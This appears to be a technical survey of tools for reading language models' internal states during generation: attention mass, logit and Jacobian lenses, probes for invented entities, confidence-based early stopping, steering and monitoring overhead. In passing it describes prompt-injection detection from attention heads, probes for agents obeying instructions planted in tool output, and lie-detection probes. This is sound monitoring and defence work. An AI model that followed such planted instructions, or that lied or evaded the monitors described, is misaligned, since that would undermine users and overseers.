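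A token's attention mass depends on the tokens that come after it, so it doesn't exist when the model writes the token and keeps changing until the text is complete. TokenScope records the attention weights during generation, but the final measure can only be computed afterward.

The formula also favours early tokens. If the first token in a text of 101 tokens receives a weight of 0.10 from each of the 100 later tokens, its attention mass is 0.10. If token 91 receives the same weight from each of the 10 tokens after it, its attention mass is 10 × 0.10 / 100 = 0.01. Dividing by the number of later tokens for each position would give both tokens 0.10, but the scores of the last few tokens would then be averages of very few weights.

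Esmaeili writes that attention mass measures "how much a token continues to influence later decoding decisions". In the same paper, Esmaeili criticises older visualisation tools, arguing that attention alone is an incomplete guide to a model's decisions. This criticism is easier to defend than the claim about what attention mass measures.

### Does attention explain a choice?

A large attention weight doesn't guarantee a large effect. An attention head calculates a list of numbers, called a value vector, from the hidden state at each position, multiplies it by that position's weight, and adds up the results. Suppose a head gives "she" a weight of 0.8 and "pot" a weight of 0.2, but the value vector for "she" has a length of 0.1 and the one for "pot" a length of 2. The contributions then have lengths of 0.08 and 0.40, so "pot" contributes more despite its smaller weight. Tufanov, Hambardzumyan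 and colleagues (2024), in *LM Transparency Tool*, warn that attention weights may not reflect influence properly, and their program shows a map of contributions next to the map of weights.

Researchers have argued about whether attention weights explain a model's output since 2019, when Jain and Wallace showed that they could often replace a text classifier's attention weights with very different ones and get the same prediction. They argued that if several sets of weights fit equally well, none of them is the explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that an explanation can be reasonable without being the only one, and that a normally trained model wouldn't produce the replacement weights. Both pairs studied recurrent networks, an older design with a single layer of attention. A transformer has many layers, and information from one token can reach the output through several others, so a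 single layer's weights cover even less of the process.

Attention can still be a useful signal. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plug-in for vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models. One use is detecting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the model will read. The plug-in adds up how much attention certain heads give to the original instruction, and a low total is a warning sign. Other uses include ranking documents by relevance and picking the database columns needed to answer a question.

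In Ko and colleagues' published configuration, the plug-in reads 41 attention heads chosen in advance for one model. This is quite different from averaging every head and treating the dark patches in the attention map as reasons. A head can predict prompt injection well even if no one knows why the model chose a particular word.

Even a correct attention map can be hard to interpret, because a token's hidden state contains information about the text before it. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained copies of several models to reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's hidden states. This worked best with punctuation and determiners such as "the", and worst with nouns. An attention head that attends to a comma may therefore be collecting information about the whole clause before it.

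The researchers also deleted such tokens from exam questions. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 36.5% without common function words and to 41.9% without punctuation. It fell to 40.3% when GPT-4o deleted only the words and punctuation it judged unnecessary to the meaning. This is weaker evidence than the reconstruction test, because the model may just perform worse on text with missing words.

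### The logit lens

A transformer normally converts only its final hidden state into a prediction. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer:

p_l = softmax(W · norm(h_l))

Here h_l is the hidden state after layer l, norm is the model's final rescaling step, and W contains the stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. The result is the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer. In the toy example, the lens might show "the" in an early layer, "soup" in a middle one and "tea" in the last.

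Razzhigaev and colleagues' toolkit displays these predictions and also calculates the negative log-probability of the actual next token at every layer. A sharp fall at one layer suggests that the prediction formed there. When they gave Llama 3 8B the German words for the numbers from one to seven, the predictions in the middle layers were mostly English, and the German words appeared only in later layers.

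The lens can only show a layer's internal state as tokens from the vocabulary, so English tokens in its output don't prove that the model represents ideas in English. If a middle layer represented the number seven in a form that belongs to no language, the closest token might still be "seven", because most of the training text was English.

The method also assumes that early layers represent information in the same way as the last one. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* calls this assumption faulty. Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens in 2026 to correct for the difference. jspace, an open reimplementation, gives the formula:

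lens(h_l) = softmax(W · norm(J_l h_l))

The matrix J_l describes how, on average, a small change in layer l's hidden state changes the final hidden state at the same position and later ones. The jspace developers estimated it from 1,000 prompts, which takes a lot of compute, but applying the finished matrix takes little. As its title indicates, the GPT-2 post reports a failed attempt to reproduce the method on that small model, so an analyst shouldn't assume that it works equally well on every model.

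### Which tools follow a live generation

Ecco, a library that Alammar released in 2021, displays a model's internal states in a programming notebook. Esmaeili describes it as focused mainly on attention weights. Tufanov and colleagues describe it more accurately, grouping it with tools for token influence, the logit lens and the activity of individual neurons.

Tufanov and colleagues' tool runs one forward pass on a sentence and traces the prediction backwards, keeping only the connections that contributed most. The user can then click on a layer, head or neuron to see which tokens it made more or less likely. In one example, a small model called OPT-125m has to predict the year a war ended, given that it began in 1732. Neurons in layer 10 raise the probability of numbers above 32, which would put the war's end after its start.

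The tool is about 100 times as fast as methods that alter parts of the model one at a time and measure the effect, because it estimates importance from a single pass. To confirm the finding about layer 10, an analyst would still have to switch off those neurons and check whether the model started to write impossible dates.

| Tool | What it reads | Text it works on |
|---|---|---|
| Ecco | Logit lens, neuron activity, token influence | Text the model has just generated |
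| LM Transparency Tool | Attention, contributions, logit lens, neurons | A fixed sentence |
| LLM-Microscope | Logit lens, hidden-state measures | A fixed text |
| TransformerLens | Almost any internal value | Either |
| TokenScope | Token probabilities and attention weights | Text in progress |

TransformerLens is a programming library, so researchers can use it both while a model generates text and while it processes a given text. They attach functions called hooks to points in the model, and the hooks run on every forward pass. The TransformerLens wrapper for LIT handles only given texts.

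Some tools record a model's internal states while it writes but leave the analysis until later. The system in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) saves hidden states during generation and applies the logit lens afterwards. *vLLM-Lens*, another vLLM plug-in, returns the recorded states only after the model has finished an answer.

### A probe at work

The simplest probes are linear. They multiply each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight, add the results and a constant b, and convert the total into a score between 0 and 1:

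p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a model is writing "The ruling was written by Judge Mercer", and there was no such judge. For simplicity, its hidden states have only three numbers. The probe's weights are (0.8, −0.6, 1.0) and b is −2:

1. The sampler picks "Judge", and the model processes it in order to predict the next token. The hidden state is (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), so the total is −1.42 and the score is 0.19.
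2. The sampler picks "Mercer". The hidden state is (2.0, −1.0, 1.5), the total is 1.7 and the score is 0.85.
3. If the threshold is 0.5, the software flags "Mercer" and can mark it, stop the answer or have the model try again.

The model computes a token's own hidden state only when it processes that token as input, during the step that predicts the next one. To keep the reader from seeing "Mercer", the software would therefore have to delay the display by at least one token.

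Running a probe adds very little computation. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), generating an answer took 4.3 seconds and a probe took 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds, at most about 0.15% of that time.

### Detecting invented names, dates and citations

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes of this kind to detect invented entities, such as people, dates and citations. They chose entities instead of whole claims because an entity occupies specific tokens, so software can classify it as soon as it appears.

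To get labels, the researchers had several models write long, detailed answers to factual questions. Claude 4 Sonnet then marked the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence and labelled each entity as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted the last two labels as hallucinations, so a true but obscure fact could be counted as a hallucination.

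To check the labels, a person independently labelled 50 entities and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. In a separate set of texts with planted errors, the labelling procedure caught 729 of 904 errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

Training has to deal with the fact that an error may occupy only part of an entity. In "born in 2002", perhaps only "02" is wrong. The researchers combined two penalties:

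loss = (1 − ω) Σ_i w_i · BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω Σ_s BCE(y_s, max_(i in s) p_i)

BCE is a standard penalty that grows as the score p gets further from the correct label y, which is 1 for invented and 0 otherwise. The first sum covers every token and gives those inside entities ten times the weight of the rest. The second includes only the highest-scoring token in each entity s. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, which shifts the probe's training from all the tokens to the highest-scoring one in each entity.

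The training data for the two main models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, came to about 25,000 answers. The researchers also trained "LoRA probes", which add small trainable adjustments to the model's earlier layers. The results below are AUCs for the 70B model. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen invented entity scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Long factual answers | Medical answers | Short trivia | Maths |
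|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The researchers did not train the probes on either the medical or the maths test set. The maths result suggests that the probes learned something broader than how to spot invented entities. Maths solutions have no entities to mark, so the maths scores are for whole solutions.

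Linear probes weren't always the best method with the smaller Llama model. Plain entropy scored higher on short trivia (0.94 compared with 0.92), and semantic entropy was slightly better on maths. The probes' clearest advantage is in long answers.

LoRA probes are more accurate but alter the model they monitor. A penalty for changing the model's predictions greatly reduced this side effect in the smaller model and lowered the AUC only from about 0.894 to 0.890.

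An AUC of 0.90 is still too low for many uses. In long factual answers, the best probe caught 72% of invented entities at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of real ones. If 100 of 1,000 entities were invented, it would flag 72 of them along with 90 real ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false.

On long answers, probes trained only on short answers had an AUC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones, and adding more short examples didn't close the gap. The method can also miss errors that involve only real entities, such as crediting a real book to the wrong real author.

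A probe can detect a problem without explaining its cause. A high score for "Mercer" means that the hidden state resembles those that accompanied invented entities in the probe's training data. The score doesn't show which part of the prompt, or what gap in the model's knowledge, led to the name. It doesn't even show that the model uses the pattern the probe found.

Obeso and colleagues also ran one model's text through a second model and applied the second model's probe. The AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the second model's result on its own text. The second model had no access to the first model's hidden states, so most of the signal must have been recoverable from the text. Finding a cause requires changing the hidden states and observing the output. Obeso and colleagues cite earlier work that did this and found directions in the hidden states that represent whether a model has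 information about an entity and that affect whether it answers or declines.

### Newer work on probes

Results from 2026 differ on how much can be learned from hidden states at individual tokens. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), linear probes had an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.57, barely better than guessing. Probes that also used the order of the hidden states reached about 0.63. The researchers' own method, which didn't use hidden states, scored between 0.77 and 0.83. They then tried all 32 layers of a Llama 2 model, in case the first test had missed the right one, but no probe matched their method.

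The two studies scored different things. Obeso and colleagues gave each entity the score of its highest-scoring token, so one revealing token was enough to flag the entity. A test that scores every token separately penalises a probe for giving low scores to the harmless parts of an invented name. Differences in the labels and training data may matter too. Until someone runs both methods on the same data, the high figures shouldn't be taken as typical of probes.

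*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) extends probes to the steps of a model's reasoning. Combining the hidden states of all the tokens so far would give each new step less weight as the text grows. In an average over 100 steps of equal length, the latest step has only 1% of the weight, so a mistake there has little effect on the average.

Some probes run even earlier. Ko and colleagues include one that estimates the risk of a false answer from the prompt, before the sampler picks the first token. Another estimates whether an agent's next action will follow an instruction that someone planted in a tool's output.

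### Changing the output before it is finished

A replay can produce the same probe scores a day later, but by then the reader has seen the answer. Obeso and colleagues tested software that monitored live scores as Llama 3.3 70B answered short factual questions. If any token's score passed a threshold, the software stopped the answer and replaced it with a statement such as "I don't know".

Without monitoring, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but meaningfully reducing false answers also removed around half of the correct ones. The researchers consider this impractical for real use.

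Software can also change the hidden states, which is called steering. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) describes a method that reads the hidden state at layer 12 and compares it with a stored pattern for requests the model should refuse. If the two are similar enough, the software adds a "refusal" vector to the hidden states at layers 15 to 23. Both steps happen within one forward pass, before the model produces any probabilities. The interpretability company Goodfire reports in *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* that it steered Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, in the middle of its reasoning.

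#### Stopping weak attempts early

Early stopping doesn't need hidden states. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use only the output probabilities. They start from a common way to improve accuracy on maths problems, which is to have a model write hundreds of solutions and take the most common answer. Their method, DeepConf, abandons solutions in which the model becomes unsure. It measures confidence at each token from the k most probable candidates:

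C_i = −(1/k) Σ_(j=1)^k log P_i(j)

A higher value means more confidence. When one token has nearly all the probability, the others have very little, so the negatives of their logarithms are large and raise the value. For example, probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 give 1.70, while 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 3.46.

DeepConf then works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 complete solutions. For each one, the software averages the confidence over every stretch of 2,048 tokens and notes the lowest average.
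2. It sets a threshold that only the best 10% of these solutions stay above. (A more cautious version keeps the best 90%.)
3. The model writes further solutions, and the software stops any solution as soon as its latest average falls below the threshold.
4. The remaining solutions vote, with more confident ones counting for more. The process ends when one answer has 95% of the vote or the model has started 512 solutions.

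With the stricter threshold, the software should abandon roughly nine out of ten new solutions partway. The table compares this version with ordinary voting over 512 complete solutions.

| Model and competition | Voting | DeepConf | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.9% | 84.7% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 77.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 80.1% | 80.2% | 52.9% |
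| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 93.3% | 92.4% | 55.7% |

The token savings are more consistent than the accuracy gains. Some of the savings come from ending the vote early, since ordinary voting always used all 512 solutions. The researchers drew their solutions from a pool of 4,096 complete ones per problem, so the results don't show how much time a working system would save.

Fu and colleagues report the 84.7% saving and an accuracy of 99.9% on AIME 2025 together in their abstract, but the two figures come from different experiments. To reach 99.9%, the model had to finish all 512 solutions, and the software then kept the 10% with the most confident endings.

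The main weakness of filtering by confidence is that if a model makes the same mistake with high confidence every time, filtering removes the hesitant solutions that might have been right. With filtering, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on HMMT 2025 fell from 92.8% to 92.0%. Low confidence can mark the stretch where a solution became shaky, but it doesn't show which earlier step was wrong.

Other methods shorten a single solution. DEER, one of the rules in *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025), inserts a sentence stating that the thinking is finished, has the model begin its final answer and measures the model's confidence. Another rule uses entropy at the same point. As with other forced text, the model might have reached a different conclusion by itself.

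### How much data there is to store

Keeping everything for later is possible, but the amounts grow quickly. Take a model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, stored in 16 bits (2 bytes) each. Llama 3.1 8B has this number of layers and this width. One hidden state per layer takes

32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes per token,

or about 262 KB. A text of 2,000 tokens needs about 524 MB.

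Attention weights take more. Token 1 has one weight per head, token 2 has two, and so on, since each token attends to itself and everything before it. For 2,000 tokens, that makes 2,000 × 2,001 / 2 = 2,001,000 weights per head, and the total is

2,001,000 × 32 × 32 × 2 ≈ 4.1 billion bytes,

or 4.1 GB. Software that stores the full square, including the empty half for later tokens, needs 8.2 GB. With a text ten times as long, the hidden states take ten times the space and the attention weights about a hundred times, or 410 GB.

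The token IDs for the same 2,000-token text fit in 8 KB at 4 bytes each, so saving the IDs and replaying the text later is more practical for most purposes. A live probe also avoids the storage problem, because it reads one layer, calculates a score and discards the rest.

### Why fast software doesn't keep attention weights

Most serving software never has the full set of attention weights in memory because it uses FlashAttention, which Blum and colleagues explain. The software loads the earlier tokens in blocks that fit into a small, fast memory on the GPU. For each block, it calculates raw scores, adds their effect to a running result and discards them. It also keeps a running softmax total, because it needs the final total to turn scores into weights. That total is complete only after the last block, when the scores from earlier blocks are gone.

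Tools recover attention weights in different ways. Ko and colleagues' plug-in saves the inputs to the attention calculation and recomputes the weights for chosen heads. Blum and colleagues modified FlashAttention to export only weights above a threshold. Because the weights for each token add up to 1, at most 100 can be 0.01 or higher, however long the text is. In a test with prompts of about 16,000 tokens, exporting weights this way increased the time per token by 4.9%, compared with 22.7% for recomputing them.

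### What live monitoring costs

Hidden states are easier to get, but reading them can still slow a model down a lot. Fast serving software records the GPU operations for a forward pass once and then replays them, so the CPU doesn't have to launch each one separately. Older research tools insert ordinary Python code between the operations, which makes this kind of replay impossible.

*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents DMI-Lib, which avoids the problem by copying internal states to a separate area of GPU memory and moving them to the main computer in the background. ProjectDMX, the project behind DMI-Lib, also tests vLLM's built-in method in its own comparison, *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*. According to ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, the documented version of vLLM's method saves hidden states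 only for the prompt, not for the answer.

| Tool | Task | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Steering one layer | 443% more time per token |
| NNsight | Steering one layer | 154% more time per token |
| OrigaMI | Steering one layer | 1.2% more time per token |
| vLLM-Lens | Recording one layer | About 20% |
| DMI-Lib | Recording many internal states | 0.4% to 6.8% in batches, about 6% in live serving |
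| vLLM's built-in method | Recording hidden states of the prompt | 20% to 42% slower prompt processing |

Blum and colleagues measured the first three rows, and the developers of vLLM-Lens and DMI-Lib measured the rest. The tests used different models and hardware, so only those three rows are directly comparable. All the developers also compared their own tool with rivals. *vLLM-Lens* acknowledges that its tests ran on the computers its developers had tuned it for, and that an unreleased version of NNsight matched its speed on one GPU.

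More recent tools give access to more of the model. Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, describes software that can read or change 34 kinds of internal value at close to normal serving speed. Researchers can now study very large models this way too. With vLLM-Lens, testing three lie-detection probes on the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.5 took under four and a half minutes for 371 examples.

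More complex analysis still takes more time and memory. Sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into thousands of more interpretable features, added 2.6% to 9.1% to the time per token in Blum and colleagues' tests on one layer, and 13.5% to 42.8% on five. They also take up GPU memory that the server could use for other requests, so Blum and colleagues' system can switch monitors on and off without a restart. Blum and colleagues report that Anthropic has evaluated a similar way to save compute, running more elaborate probes only on requests that a simpler one flags as suspicious.

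Recording a model's internal states can also slightly change them. Yu and colleagues found that most of their recording points left a small Qwen model's output bit-for-bit identical. But in BF16, reading two of the inputs to the attention calculation prevented the software from merging some operations, which changed the rounding. Such rounding differences could occasionally make a model write a different answer than it would have without monitoring.
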